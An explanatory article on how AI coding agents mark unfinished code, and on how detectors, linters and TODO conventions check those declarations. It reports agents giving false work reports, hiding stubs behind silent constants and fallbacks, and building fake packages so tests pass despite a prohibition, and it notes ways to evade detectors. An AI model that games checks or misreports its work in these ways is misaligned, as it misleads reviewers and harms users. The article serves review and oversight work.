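# How AI coding agents can declare intentional stubs, and whether the declarations can be trusted

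## Why a deliberate stub is hard to tell from a hidden one

An intentional stub is a part of a program that its author leaves unwritten on purpose, usually because the work is planned for later. Programmers used stubs long before AI, but stubs have become harder to manage now that AI coding agents write so much code. An agent can also leave a part unwritten and hide the gap, and a reviewer or an automated check may not be able to tell the two apart. Some checks even block the stubs an agent declares while passing the ones it hides.

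A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop with outside tools. It edits files, runs commands and tests, takes in the results and continues until it treats the task as complete. Code-completion assistants, by contrast, suggest a line or a block at a time. Adoption of agents has been quick. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 128,018 active GitHub repositories, of which between 22.20% and 28.66% showed traces of agent use by February 2026.

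An agent's work usually reaches a shared code base as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project into another. Reviewers comment on individual lines, automated checks run against the change, and the page shows which required reviews or checks still block the merge. The agent also writes a report of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that a developer often reads only this report before accepting the work. They examined 435 such reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%).

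Many teams therefore add a placeholder detector, a program or AI reviewer that searches a code change for stubs before the merge. Simple detectors match text, such as the comment "TODO" or an empty function body. More elaborate ones send the code to a language model with a written definition of unfinished code.

The word "stub" has a different meaning in testing. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows a test of a payment function in which a fake bank client replaces the real one. The tester scripts the fake's answers (a time-out on the first call, a success on the next) to see whether the function retries. A test stub of this kind is finished work and belongs in the test code. A placeholder detector instead looks for a function or component in the program itself that does not do what its name implies.

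### Why teams merge unfinished code

Large features are easier to build and review in pieces, but some pieces have to refer to others that nobody has written yet. Google's guide to small changes, in the bilingual copy *小的 CL 變更清單 (Small CLs)*, advises programmers to consider creating shared code or stubs that isolate the layers of a system. The team first agrees on each function's name, inputs and outputs, so that one person can write the screens that call `refund()` while another writes `refund()` itself.

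Staged delivery has a similar effect. *Shrinking your code review*, a 2015 post, recommends splitting big changes so that each merged pull request stands alone, and mentions that the split may require code specific to the halfway state, such as a test confirming that some path is not implemented yet. But Google warns in a testing handout that some features cannot safely go in half-built, and suggests putting them behind a flag that keeps the new code off until it is ready.

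Project maintainers reject some unfinished work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent pull requests by the reason for rejection and attributed 15 to incomplete implementation. It used a separate category for pull requests that contained only set-up, configuration or scaffolding. Because the sample includes only rejections, it can't show how many stubs maintainers knowingly accepted.

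### A payments change

Suppose that an agent adds payments to an online shop, and that its pull request contains these three functions:

```python
def charge(card, amount):
    return bank.authorize(card, amount)

def refund(payment_id, amount):
    raise NotImplementedError("refunds: see issue 412")

def fx_rate(source, target):
    return 1.0
```

`charge()` works. `refund()` stops the program with an error that cites issue 412 in the team's tracker. `fx_rate()` should look up the exchange rate between two currencies, but it always returns 1.0, so a customer who pays for a 100-euro order in yen would pay 100 yen. The function has no comment and raises no error, and a test that uses only one currency will pass because 1.0 is then the correct rate.

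In the pull request description, the agent correctly lists `refund()` as unfinished but leaves out a second unfinished function.

`fx_rate()` is a silent stub because it returns a plausible value with no sign that anything is missing. A reader can't tell from the code whether the agent took a shortcut and kept quiet, or put in a temporary value and lost track of it. Plain bugs can look the same. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix missing-table errors in a database. It added calls to a set-up routine and reported that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every command it received because each one began with a comment. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and getting the same errors. A search for placeholder wording would have found nothing.

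### Declared and approved

Detectors often conflate two questions that a team needs to keep separate. The first is whether the agent declared the stub by stating, in code or in prose, that a named part is unfinished. The second is whether someone other than the agent approved the stub by deciding that the part may stay unfinished for now.

Take `refund()` first, and suppose the lead engineer has moved refunds to the next release and recorded the decision in issue 412. The stub is then both declared and approved. If a detector flags it, the flag is a false positive, because the code is acceptable as it stands. The sensible response is to exempt the stub, so that the detector doesn't flag it when it sees the declaration.

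Suppose the task did call for refunds, and the agent gave up because it could not reach the bank's refund service. The declaration is still true, but nobody has agreed to go without refunds, and the team may well refuse the merge. It has no reason to treat the agent's account as deceptive, though, because an agent can report an unfinished task accurately, as Yang and colleagues observe. Some evidence suggests that such admissions deserve belief. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the builders had received. Nine reports conflicted with these records, and in all nine the builder had claimed completion. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports where the builder admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, and a report can be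 accurate about what it admits but still omit something, as the payments list does.

A stub can also be approved but undeclared. Perhaps the shop sells only in euros, and its owner told the team in a meeting that a rate of 1.0 would do until it opened abroad. `fx_rate()` is harmless for now. But a developer who missed the meeting, or a new agent session, might later add a second currency and assume from the function's name that it returns a real rate. A comment would prevent that mistake, so flagging the stub does some good even though the decision behind it was sound.

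The remaining case is a stub that nobody declared or approved. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tried to provoke such stubs by building small repositories whose tests needed a software package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for instance because it was on a private server and they lacked the password. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a replacement package or altered the tests. In the first runs, on two existing set-up systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, the agents tried a normal installation, failed, and in almost every case wrote a local stub. Both systems reported success.

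Matter then added a rule to the SetupX prompt that forbade replacement packages and told the agent to report that the environment could not be configured. The tests still passed in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one log, the agent repeated the prohibition and then built a replacement package, describing it as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". The counts come from test results, not from a reading of every agent's closing message, so they are stronger evidence that the stubs were unapproved than that the agents failed to disclose them. The rule comparison also covers only one model, Qwen3.5 Plus. Still, the stubs were real, and nothing in the success verdicts indicated that they were there.

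### How the INCOMPLETE rule treats the two functions

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually explicit definition of unfinished code, written for an AI reviewer. The study tested whether agents have more trouble building on code by other agents than on code by people. The researchers removed the bodies of selected functions in existing benchmark tasks, but not their names and parameters, and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. The reviewer, a language model called DeepSeek-V4 Pro, then compared each agent's version with the human original and assigned the difference to one of ten categories.

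The category for outright agent failure is INCOMPLETE, and it takes precedence over the other nine. It applies when the agent left at least one of the emptied functions in a non-working or placeholder state. The instructions to the model list the signs:

- an empty body;
- an explicit "not implemented" error, in any of several programming languages;
- any error whose message contains wording such as "TODO", "placeholder" or "finish later";
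- a return statement with a comment that puts the work off, such as `return None # TODO`.

A function that returns a constant regardless of its inputs counts as INCOMPLETE only if it comes with a placeholder comment or stub wording.

Under this rule `refund()` is INCOMPLETE. The reference to issue 412 and the entry in the pull request make no difference, because the model is instructed to judge from the code alone. `fx_rate()` passes because it returns a constant with no comment. If the agent had admitted the stub by writing `return 1.0  # TODO: real rates`, the rule would have flagged the function, even though its behavior would be the same. An agent could also clear the flag on `refund()` by replacing the error with `return True`, but the shop would then falsely tell customers that their money was on its way.

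Patel and colleagues spare constants because, they say, a constant "may be the intended implementation". They are right. A function that gives the number of decimal places in the euro should always return 2, and even `fx_rate()` would be correct in a shop that only ever uses one currency. A detector that flagged every constant would add false positives.

The rule also suits the job they wrote it for. Every function on their list had to be filled in and nobody had approved deferring any of them, so a "not implemented" error was a failure however openly the agent raised it. They also had reason to be lenient towards constants. The code had passed its tests, and the model was given the human version alongside it, so it had a chance to record a suspicious constant under one of the other categories.

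A merge gate, meaning a check that a pull request must pass before anyone can merge it, has much less information to use. A new feature has no human version to compare with, and no list of functions that must be finished unless the team writes one. The agent may have written the tests itself. Only the rule's search for admissions of unfinished work remains usable, so the gate will stop agents that mark their stubs and pass agents that do not. Patel and colleagues never proposed the rule as a gate; the problem comes from using a scoring rule where some unfinished work is legitimate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises a related worry that when agents' reports are scored in training, one that discloses partial coverage may rate below one that claims completeness. The paper did not test whether this makes agents overclaim.

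Publicly available detectors have the same bias. The default profile of *antislop 0.3.0*, which its documentation recommends for blocking merges, looks for TODO and FIXME comments, empty functions and explicit markers such as Rust's `todo!()`. According to the documentation, this profile produces zero false positives, which can be true only if every openly marked stub counts as a defect, even if the team agreed to it. In the documentation's sample output, a broader profile flags the Python comment "for now we just return True" because it contains the phrase "for now". Without the comment, the function would still return True, but the tool would have no phrase to match.

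*NoEllipsis*, a similar checker, makes more allowance for intent. It warns about a function that only raises `NotImplementedError`, "unless abstract or clearly intentional". An abstract method is one that a programmer deliberately leaves for other classes to fill in. None of the checker's published rules covers a bare constant, so `fx_rate()` would pass here as well. For other cases it offers a suppression comment, and the agent could silence the warning about `refund()` by putting `# noellipsis: ignore[NE003]` beside it. An agent can write this comment without asking anyone, and its documented form holds only a rule number, so a later reviewer can see that the warning was suppressed but not why.

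### What a declaration has to state

A declaration is useful to a reviewer or a later check only if it states which part is unfinished, why, until when, and who agreed.

A declaration should name the stubbed code and say how much of it is stubbed. A reviewer can check "`refund()` raises an error for every payment" against the code, but "Refunds need more work" is too vague to check. Exact names also make omissions easier to spot, because a reviewer can look for functions that are missing from the list.

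The reason for a stub matters because it affects what the reviewer should do. If the plan puts refunds in the next release, the reviewer has nothing to do. If the bank's test server rejected the agent's credentials, somebody should get new ones, and the work could perhaps be finished the same afternoon.

The end point can be a date, a release or an event such as the closing of issue 412. Without one, a temporary approval to leave a part unfinished tends to last longer than it should. For example, the owner's agreement to the euro-only exchange rate was reasonable only until the shop opened abroad.

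An agent cannot supply the last item from its own knowledge of the code. The declaration has to include the name of the person who agreed and the place where they recorded the decision, because an agent can type "approved by the lead engineer" as easily as "TODO". If nobody has agreed yet, the agent should state that in the declaration so the reviewer knows a decision is still needed. The message in `refund()` is a decent start. It identifies the function, and issue 412 may well contain the reason and the deadline. But nothing in the pull request shows that anyone accepted the delay, and the agent may have opened issue 412 itself.

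## Not-implemented errors as declarations

Besides giving the message about issue 412, `refund()` stops the program, so people who never open the code or the pull request learn that refunds don't work as soon as they try one.

Suppose a customer cancels an order and the shop's code calls `refund()`. The function's only line creates and raises an error object containing the message, so `refund()` ends without returning a value. Python then checks whether the function that called `refund()` has a handler, meaning code that deals with errors (`except` in Python, `catch` in many other languages). If it has none, that function ends too, and Python checks its caller. If no caller has a handler, the program stops and prints a traceback, which lists the calls that led to the error, with file names and line numbers, and ends with the message.

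A program that calls `fx_rate()` keeps running, so the shop may notice the wrong charges only when somebody compares the month's takings with its orders. By then, nothing points back to the function. A raised error can't cause this kind of damage because it leaves no return value for other code to use, and its traceback identifies the unfinished line. The error therefore serves as a disclosure on first use, even if the agent leaves the function out of its report.

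However, a bare `raise NotImplementedError` gives no reason for the stub and no sign that anyone approved it, and only people who run that part of the program see it.

### Fallbacks that hide the gap

Agents often write code that avoids the interruption. Goedecke's *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* gives the example of asking OpenAI's Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic. The Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network, suits this task. The agent will usually add a fallback, a simpler method that runs if the Louvain code fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The user sees groups either way and may not know whether the Louvain code ever worked. Goedecke has noticed the same habit in Claude Code and Copilot. If a program's request to an AI model fails, for instance, the agent's code will probably return a fixed reply.

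Goedecke finds these fallbacks most frustrating in prototypes. In a production app, a programmer can easily remove them before submitting a change. Someone testing a new idea usually runs the program and measures the result without reading every line, so they may be measuring the fallback instead of the idea. A not-implemented error would have stopped the experiment with an obvious failure.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) illustrates the pattern with a few lines of Python. When a function fails to save some data, it logs a warning and returns `{"status": "ok"}`, the same value it returns after a success. Parris built a scanner for this and related patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 high-severity findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.80. The findings are pattern matches, and Parris accepts that some of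 the flagged behaviour is intentional. The two groups also came from different repositories, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap.

Goedecke and Parris both suspect that training teaches models to add fallbacks. Goedecke guesses that code with fallbacks succeeds more often during reinforcement learning. Parris proposes that human raters mark down a crash more heavily than a wrong or degraded result. Neither tested their explanation by training a model.

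Weaker models often give even less sign that code is unfinished. In *Decalage* (2026), a study of code from small language models, more than a quarter of the generated functions were stubs. Empty bodies alone accounted for 18.2% of all functions. An empty function usually runs without an error, so the program continues as if the work had been done.

### What the error means in each language

Python's `NotImplementedError` has two official uses, and the line of code is identical in both. The older use is for abstract methods. Real Python's *NotImplementedError* gives the example of a class `Animal` whose `speak()` method raises the error, so that each kind of animal has to supply its own version. `Animal.speak()` itself is finished, and nobody will fill it in later. A 2016 documentation patch, *Clarify the use cases of NotImplemented in the docs*, added the second use, which is to show during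 development that "the real implementation still needs to be added". mathspp's *149* points out that Python's documentation advises against a third use, for operations that a class will never support.

Python also has a stricter way to mark abstract methods. A programmer can base a class on `ABC` (short for abstract base class) and put `@abstractmethod` above the method. Python then won't create an object of that class, so the method no longer needs to raise `NotImplementedError` to force an override. In the forum thread *AbstractMethods and NotImplementedError*, a developer asked whether the documentation should stop recommending the error. Cameron Simpson replied that abstract classes don't have to use `ABC`, and that the error is a sensible signal in those that don't. Python's own library has many abstract classes without `ABC`. Langa (2021), in *change tracemalloc.BaseFilter to an abstract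 class*, noted that some base classes there have "Abstract" in their names and still rely on the error alone.

Developers who use `@abstractmethod` disagree about what to put in the method body. In *Can we make AbstractContextManager.__exit__ concrete?*, one participant said they left most abstract methods empty, while another could not remember writing one that didn't raise an error. A detector therefore can't tell from the body alone whether a method is abstract.

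Python also has a constant, `NotImplemented`, that is easy to confuse with `NotImplementedError`. Certain special methods return it when they can't handle another object's type. It is an ordinary value, so if an agent wrote `return NotImplemented` in `refund()`, the function would return normally and the shop's code would keep running.

Rust separates planned work from other gaps. Its macros `todo!()` and `unimplemented!()` both cause a panic, which by default ends the running thread with an error message. According to Rust's *Macro todo*, programmers use `todo!()` to convey that they intend to write the code later, and its message is "not yet implemented". Using `unimplemented!()` conveys no such intent, and its message is only "not implemented". Rust's *Macro unimplemented* gives the example of a type that must have a function `baz()` to satisfy an interface, although `baz()` makes no sense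 for that type.

When `todo!()` was still a proposal, Rust developers argued about how it should differ from `unimplemented!()`. The opening post in *The `todo` macro in Rust* objected that a TODO is normally deleted once somebody does the work, whereas a "not implemented" error may be permanent. One reply suggested `todo!()` for planned code and `unimplemented!()` for functions that exist only because an interface requires them. Another possible convention was to use `todo!()` while working on a pull request and never merge it into the main branch. Under that convention, a team would have to merge an approved stub as `unimplemented!()`, and the code would no longer indicate that the work is still to come.

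Kotlin and C# give their not-implemented errors clearer official meanings. Kotlin's *TODO* describes a function that always throws `NotImplementedError` and accepts a string explaining why the code is missing. For C#, Microsoft advises treating `NotImplementedException` as synonymous with "still in development". It recommends `NotSupportedException` for an operation that can't exist, such as converting a date to a 32-bit integer, and `PlatformNotSupportedException` for one missing only on certain systems.

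C# programmers use `NotImplementedException` more loosely than the advice recommends. An index of .NET source code, *1 type derived from NotImplementedException*, shows 5,651 places that create the exception. Some are in test classes, where a fake list needs an `Add()` method that nobody will call. In *259 references to NotImplementedException*, code in .NET's own tools throws the exception when it encounters an "unexpected operation type" or an unsupported combination of inputs. A detector that took Microsoft's definition literally would report all of these as work in progress.

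Java's standard library offers `UnsupportedOperationException`, which doesn't indicate whether the operation is planned. The add-on library Commons Lang fills the gap with its own `NotImplementedException`, which Apache Commons describes as an "exception based TODO tag". It has a separate field for an issue number or web address, so a Java version of `refund()` could contain:

```java
throw new NotImplementedException("refunds not written yet", "ISSUE-412");
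```

A tool can read the second value without searching the message for a number. But the field accepts any text, so the reference still needs checking against the issue tracker.

### Classifying the errors from the syntax tree

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, a nested record of its classes, functions and statements. A detector that reads the tree can distinguish a real `raise` statement from the same words in a comment, and it can look at the surrounding function and class. The following pseudocode uses that context to separate abstract methods, permanently unsupported operations and unfinished functions:

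```text
for each statement R that raises a not-implemented
                          or not-supported error:
    f = the function that contains R
    c = the class that contains f, if there is one
    alone = R is the only statement in f, ignoring its description

    if f has an abstract mark that the language enforces:
        label R "abstract method"
    else if alone, and subclasses of c override f,
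            and no code creates an object of c itself:
        label R "probably an abstract method"
    else if the error is exactly NotSupportedException,
            PlatformNotSupportedException
            or UnsupportedOperationException:
        label R "unsupported operation"
    else if alone:
        label R "unfinished function"
    else:
        label R "unclear: ask a reviewer"
```

`refund()` belongs to no class and does nothing but raise a not-implemented error, so it counts as unfinished. `Animal.speak()` counts as probably abstract if the program creates dogs and cats but never a plain `Animal`.

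The first test counts a mark only if the language enforces it, because Python ignores `@abstractmethod` in a class that isn't set up for it. Without that condition, an agent could exempt any unfinished method by adding one line above it. In a class based on `ABC`, a false mark would soon be noticed, because Python would raise an error when the program tried to create an object of that class.

In Java, the detector needs to match `UnsupportedOperationException` exactly, because Apache's `NotImplementedException` is a subtype of it. A detector that accepted subtypes would label unfinished functions that throw Apache's exception as permanently unsupported. Even an exact match is only a best guess, because a programmer without Apache's library may throw `UnsupportedOperationException` for unfinished work. In Python, if a programmer ignores the official advice and raises `NotImplementedError`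 for an operation that will never exist, the detector wrongly labels it an "unfinished function".

The last label covers functions that work for some inputs and raise an error for others. For example, if `refund()` handled cards but not gift vouchers, the tree would show an error inside one branch, but not whether voucher refunds were planned.

Test cases in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, show the limits of this method. In one, the function that the program is supposed to use raises "implementation pending", while a second function beside it contains an attempt at the logic. The pseudocode correctly labels the first function unfinished, even though a reader skimming the file might think the work was there. In another case, a function that should remove trailing zeros from a version number removes trailing non-zero parts instead, because of one wrong comparison.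 The loop never examines this function or `fx_rate()`, because neither raises an error.

### Which linters flag these errors

Linters, programs that check code against a set of rules, can find most of these forms but do not check whether anyone approved them. Rust's linter, Clippy, has one rule for `todo!()` and another for `unimplemented!()`. Both are off by default, and Rust's *Clippy* gives the `todo` rule as an example of an extra restriction for automated checks. Clippy's source code shows that the `todo` rule checks only the macro's name, so `todo!("refunds: see issue 412")` gets the same warning as an empty `todo!()`.

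Following the advice in Rust's rule against `todo!()` can make a declaration less informative. The rule's source code advises programmers to finish the code or consider marking it as `unimplemented!()`. An agent that switched to `unimplemented!()` would clear the warning, unless the team had also enabled the rule against that macro, but would remove the statement that the work is still planned. A reply in *Forbid use of certain macros or functions in a project* explains that a team can set either rule to `deny` or to the stricter `forbid`, which prevents the code from overriding the setting. `forbid` therefore stops an agent from exempting its own stub, but also stops an engineer from exempting an approved one in the code.

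The Kotlin linter detekt has a rule that reports every thrown `NotImplementedError` and every call to `TODO()`. Klocwork's *KT.NOT_IMPLEMENTED_DECLARATION*, which adapts detekt's description, treats both as temporary and unfit for production. SonarQube's C# rule S3717 similarly tracks uses of `NotImplementedException`.

Pylint, a Python linter, instead treats a method that raises `NotImplementedError` as abstract and warns if a subclass doesn't override it. Klocwork reproduces this rule as *PY3.W0223*, and its sample fix is an override that contains only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. That fix is correct if the method has no work to do in that class. If the method was supposed to send a refund, the same fix would clear the warning by replacing a visible error with a stub that fails silently.

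### When a handler catches the error

A stub can raise an error that nobody ever sees. Suppose the agent also writes the function that cancels orders:

```python
def cancel_order(order):
    try:
        refund(order.payment_id, order.total)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("refund failed")
    return "Order cancelled. Your money is on its way."
```

`refund()` still raises its error, but the handler catches it and the customer sees a false message. The log entry records a failed refund but omits the error type and issue 412, so an engineer would probably suspect the bank's service first. Someone reviewing `refund()` by itself would find nothing wrong with the declaration.

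In Python, `except Exception` catches `NotImplementedError` because it is a kind of `RuntimeError`. General handlers in C# and Java also catch the corresponding exceptions. Kotlin gives some protection because, as *NotImplementedError* shows, its version is an `Error`, which a handler for `Exception` doesn't catch, though a handler for the broader type `Throwable` does. In *Quick question that just bit me, why does `TODO()`*, a developer who had run into this behavior asked the reason for it, and another replied that a missing implementation is a structural mistake in the code, unlike a problem that comes from an outside system. Rust's panics also bypass the usual error handling, in which a function returns its failure as a value, but a program can still stop a panic with `catch_unwind`.

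Microsoft advises C# programmers not to handle `NotImplementedException`, but to remove the call until the function exists. In any of these languages, a detector that has already labelled `refund()` as unfinished can apply this advice by searching for calls to it and flagging any inside a general handler. Parris's scanner looks for swallowed errors whether or not a stub raised them. When Parris gave the job to a language model, the model reported about one finding for every 44 from the rule-based scanner. Without a verified list of real faults, it is unclear how many the model missed and how many it rightly dismissed, but the gap is a reason not to rely on an AI reviewer alone.

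The handler may be several calls further up, where a search of this kind won't find it. A test can cover that case if it calls the outer function and requires the error to come out:

```python
def test_missing_refund_is_visible():
    with pytest.raises(NotImplementedError):
        cancel_order(sample_order)
```

This test fails on the code above because `cancel_order()` returns its success message. A test that called `refund()` directly would pass and miss the problem. Once somebody finishes `refund()`, the test will fail again and need replacing. Expected-failure tests handle that change more neatly.

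### When nothing runs the line

An error raised only when a function is called doesn't reveal the stub until somebody calls it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured test coverage of the code in agents' merged pull requests, with results for 1,664 in Python and 213 in Java. Tests never ran 82.3% of the 536 error-raising statements that agents had added in Python, or 67.5% of the 80 in Java.

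Those statements include ordinary checks for bad input, so the figures are not miss rates for stubs. In Python they partly reflect thin testing in general, since tests also missed 71.4% of the added return statements. The difference between the two kinds of statement is larger in Java, where tests missed 39.8% of the added return statements. Still, a team can't rely on its tests to execute a stub before a customer does.

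New tests in the same pull request offer little reassurance. In fewer than a quarter of the Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, the test changes increased coverage of the agent's own code changes. Of the rest, 74.8% added new tests, but those tests ran other code. For example, an agent could submit `refund()` with passing tests that only run `charge()`.

A syntax-tree detector fills this gap because it finds the error without running the program, but it doesn't show whether the stub matters yet. In Rust's example for `todo!()`, the program never calls the unfinished functions, and a comment notes that this is fine. One developer in the Rust discussion didn't mind "not implemented" errors in production for the same reason. So after the detector lists the stubs, a second step should trace calls from the places where users enter the program, such as buttons and web addresses,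 to see whether any reach a stub. If the shop's website already has a "Request a refund" button that leads to `refund()`, the stub should block the release even if the team approved it for the merge. Tracing can miss calls that Python chooses only while the program runs, so the button is worth testing too.

The `TODO!` macro in the small Rust package *todo* (Lib.rs, 2018) lets code run with a dummy value during development but stops the compiler from producing a release version. The team therefore learns that a function is unfinished when they try to build a release, without anyone having to call it. But during development the function behaves like a silent stub, and tests can pass on the dummy value.

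### When coverage settings leave the line out

Coverage tools list the lines that a project's tests never ran. An unreached `raise NotImplementedError` would normally be on that list, but a project can tell the tool to ignore it. The usual Python tool, coverage.py, omits from its report any line that matches one of a list of text patterns.

Coverage.py's default exclusion patterns do not include `raise NotImplementedError`, but its manual includes it in a sample list of exclusions, next to debugging code and abstract methods. Projects do use it. For example, a configuration file in the source code of Cobalt, a Google project, has the same exclusion under a comment about "defensive assertion code". The pattern makes sense for abstract methods, which no test should need to run. However, it also matches the `raise` line in `refund()`, even though that line contains a message. Python runs the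 line that defines the function when it loads the file, and Coverage.py ignores the only other line, so `refund()` counts as fully covered although no test has called it.

With its default settings, coverage.py lists a declared stub, such as an untested `raise NotImplementedError`, as missing but leaves out an untested `...`, a common placeholder for a function body. It has excluded lines that contain only `...` since version 7.10.0. A stub written this way is silent, because calling it returns Python's empty value, `None`, and raises no error.

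An agent's stub can be excluded from test coverage without the agent changing any settings. It Will Never Work in Theory's *What Code is Deliberately Excluded From Test Coverage, and Why?* (2021) summarises a study of 55 Python projects, more than a third of which deliberately excluded some code. About 75% of the excluded code had been excluded since it was written. If a project already has an exclusion pattern for not-implemented errors, the pattern will apply to the agent's new stub too, without anyone deciding whether to exclude it.

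Coverage.py records excluded lines as usual and drops them only when it writes the report. A team can therefore produce a second report from the same test run, without the exclusion patterns for `raise NotImplementedError` and `...`, and look at the unfinished functions that remain.

*Finding unneeded pragmas* (Batchelder, 2025) presents an experimental tool that lists lines that ran despite being excluded from coverage measurement. Batchelder, who maintains coverage.py, wrote it to find exclusions that a project no longer needs, but it could also help find swallowed errors. If the `raise` line in `refund()` ran and every test still passed, something caught the error. A test may have expected it, which is easy to confirm. Otherwise, the place to look is a handler like the one in `cancel_order()`.

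## TODO comments tied to a tracked issue

A raised error doesn't suit a stub that the program has to keep running past. If the shop sells only in euros, every order needs `fx_rate()` to return 1.0, and an error on its only line would stop all sales. The agent can declare the stub in a comment instead:

```python
def fx_rate(source, target):
    # TODO: issue 431 - fetch real rates before selling outside the euro area
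    return 1.0
```

The comment informs people and tools that read the code, but it doesn't change what the function returns. Payments in yen would still go wrong unless the agent also added a line that raises an error when the two currencies differ.

Without the issue number, a reader could check "TODO: fetch real rates" only against the function below it. The number adds three claims that can be checked outside the file: issue 431 exists in the tracker, it is still open, and it concerns exchange rates. A program can check the first two, and a person can check the third by reading the issue. The issue can also record the reason for the delay, who agreed to it, and the deadline. Google's Python style guide, in a copy kept by the Chromium browser project, similarly recommends bug references over other links because people track bugs and add follow-up comments to them.

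### Four levels of checking

How much a reference proves depends on how far somebody follows it.

| Level | What the check establishes | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The comment contains something written like an issue reference | TODOs with no reference | A quick text search that works offline |
| Existence | The tracker has that issue | Mistyped and invented numbers | Network access and, for a private tracker, a login token |
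| Status and subject | The issue is open and describes this gap | Comments that outlive their issue, and references to unrelated work | Almost nothing extra for the status; a reader for the subject |
| Acceptance | Someone other than the agent agreed to the delay | Delays that only the agent chose | A person's decision, recorded where the agent can't write it |

An agent can pass a form check by typing any number. An existence check is not much harder to pass in a busy tracker, where almost any small number belongs to some issue. A random number will usually fail once somebody compares the issue's subject with the code. Nothing in the code or the comment can establish acceptance.

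Looking up the issue also makes the result depend on something outside the code. An unchanged file can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday because a colleague closed the linked issue, and a tracker outage can hold up a merge. Someone fixing a spelling mistake may also have to deal with another person's unrelated TODO. A team can limit the disruption by checking only new or changed TODOs in each pull request and checking the rest overnight.

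### Rules that check only the form

Astral's *missing-todo-link (TD003)* describes a rule in Ruff, a popular Python linter, that flags TODO comments with no issue reference. The rule accepts a web address, a number such as `#003`, a bare number on the next line, or a code such as `SIXCHR-003`. It doesn't check the reference against the tracker, so `#999999` passes in a project with forty issues.

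The rule can also reject a good reference because of where it appears in the comment. A user complained in Ruff's *TD003 error in regex or misleading error message* (2025) that web addresses and `#123` work anywhere in the comment, while a code like `FOOBAR-1234` works only on a line of its own. When the developers tested a small change to the rule's pattern in January 2025, Ruff (2025) reported 28 fewer warnings across 4 projects, no new ones, and no change in the other 51 projects. The TODO comments were the same in both runs, so the difference came from what the linter accepted as a valid link.

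The linter clang-tidy has a C++ rule, based on Google's style guide, that is looser still. In *Update google todo checker with style guide changes*, Khan (2025) proposed a patch to make the rule accept Google's newer format, which puts a bug reference before a hyphen and the explanation after it. The reference can be a username instead of a bug. In the patch's tests, `TODO(asdf)` followed by a few words passes, and so does `TODO(bar):` with no explanation.

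The patch also offers an automatic fix for an empty `// TODO`, which would insert the configured username and the words "some details". The result would pass the same check, so an agent that runs the linter with automatic fixes on could, without deciding to, produce a correctly formatted declaration that contains no information.

Google's guide goes beyond what the linter can check. It discourages naming a person or team as the context for a TODO, and it calls for any promise to do something later to include a specific date or event that future maintainers will understand, such as "before selling outside the euro area".

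Chromium's programmers mostly use a different layout. Chromium's *TODOs in code* recommends `TODO(crbug.com/40192027)`, accepts Google's format as a less preferred alternative, and deprecates the form with only a username. Chromium's automatic check was more permissive than this advice when developers discussed it in September 2025. Gregg Tavares proposed requiring a bug number, since owners leave the team and issues stay. Mason (2025), in *Switch from TODO(owner) to TODO(issue) going forward?*, replied that a hard requirement would be too restrictive, because a check that blocks submissions affects so many developers, and suggested changing the error message to encourage bug numbers. Developers had a similar disagreement in Chromium's *TODOs in code* (2011), where one wanted to rule out TODOs without bugs and another answered that they often wrote such notes to themselves and followed up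 on them anyway.

Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, keeps the username and makes the issue link optional. According to the documentation for Dart's *flutter_style_todos* lint rule, the name identifies someone who knows enough to explain the problem, not someone who has committed to fixing it. If an agent writes `TODO(maria)`, a reader learns at most whom to ask, not whether Maria approved the stub or even knows about it.

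Recommended TODO formats change. WebRTC's undated commit *Update recommended TODO format to latest recommendations* records that a review had mostly reverted the recommended format to the one used before 2023. An agent may have learned any of these formats from older code, and a comment that satisfies one tool can fail another, so the team should put the exact format, with an example, in the agent's instructions.

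### Rules that ban TODOs or give them a deadline

The Rust compiler's developers use different words for work due before a merge and work that can wait. Their style checker (*tidy/style.rs*) reports an error for `TODO` comments and the `todo!()` macro, which they reserve for tasks that should be done before merging. The error message recommends `FIXME` for notes that should stay in the code, and doesn't mention an issue number.

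This reaches none of the four levels, because the rule is about timing. As with Clippy's rule, citing an issue inside `todo!()` makes no difference, and a `FIXME` with no reference would not trigger the TODO rule. The convention still gives an agent a simple way to separate work it intends to finish in this pull request from work it intends to leave, as long as it chooses the word honestly.

Rust's *Coding conventions* gives the example of a line containing `unimplemented!()` with the comment "TODO write this", which can't land until the author fixes or removes the TODO. An agent could get round this rule by deleting the comment and keeping the macro, which would clear the error but leave the function unwritten. The checker also lets authors switch off individual checks with a comment in the file.

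Ruff's FIX002 rule flags every TODO comment, including those that pass TD003. Astral's *line-contains-todo (FIX002)* warns that the rule may not suit projects that use TODOs to record context for future work. A team that wants tracked TODOs should turn FIX002 off, or its agents will learn to leave out TODO comments altogether.

Ludo Technologies' *placeholder comment* describes a similar rule, which covers `FIXME`, `HACK` and even `NOTE` as well as `TODO`. Its example is a function with the comment "TODO: handle refunds". It recommends doing the work or replacing the marker with a link to a tracked issue, so that the intention is recorded somewhere that has "a close state". This is good advice for a person, but an agent facing a merge gate could clear the warning with a plain link such as "see issue 412", even if issue 412 had nothing to do with refunds.

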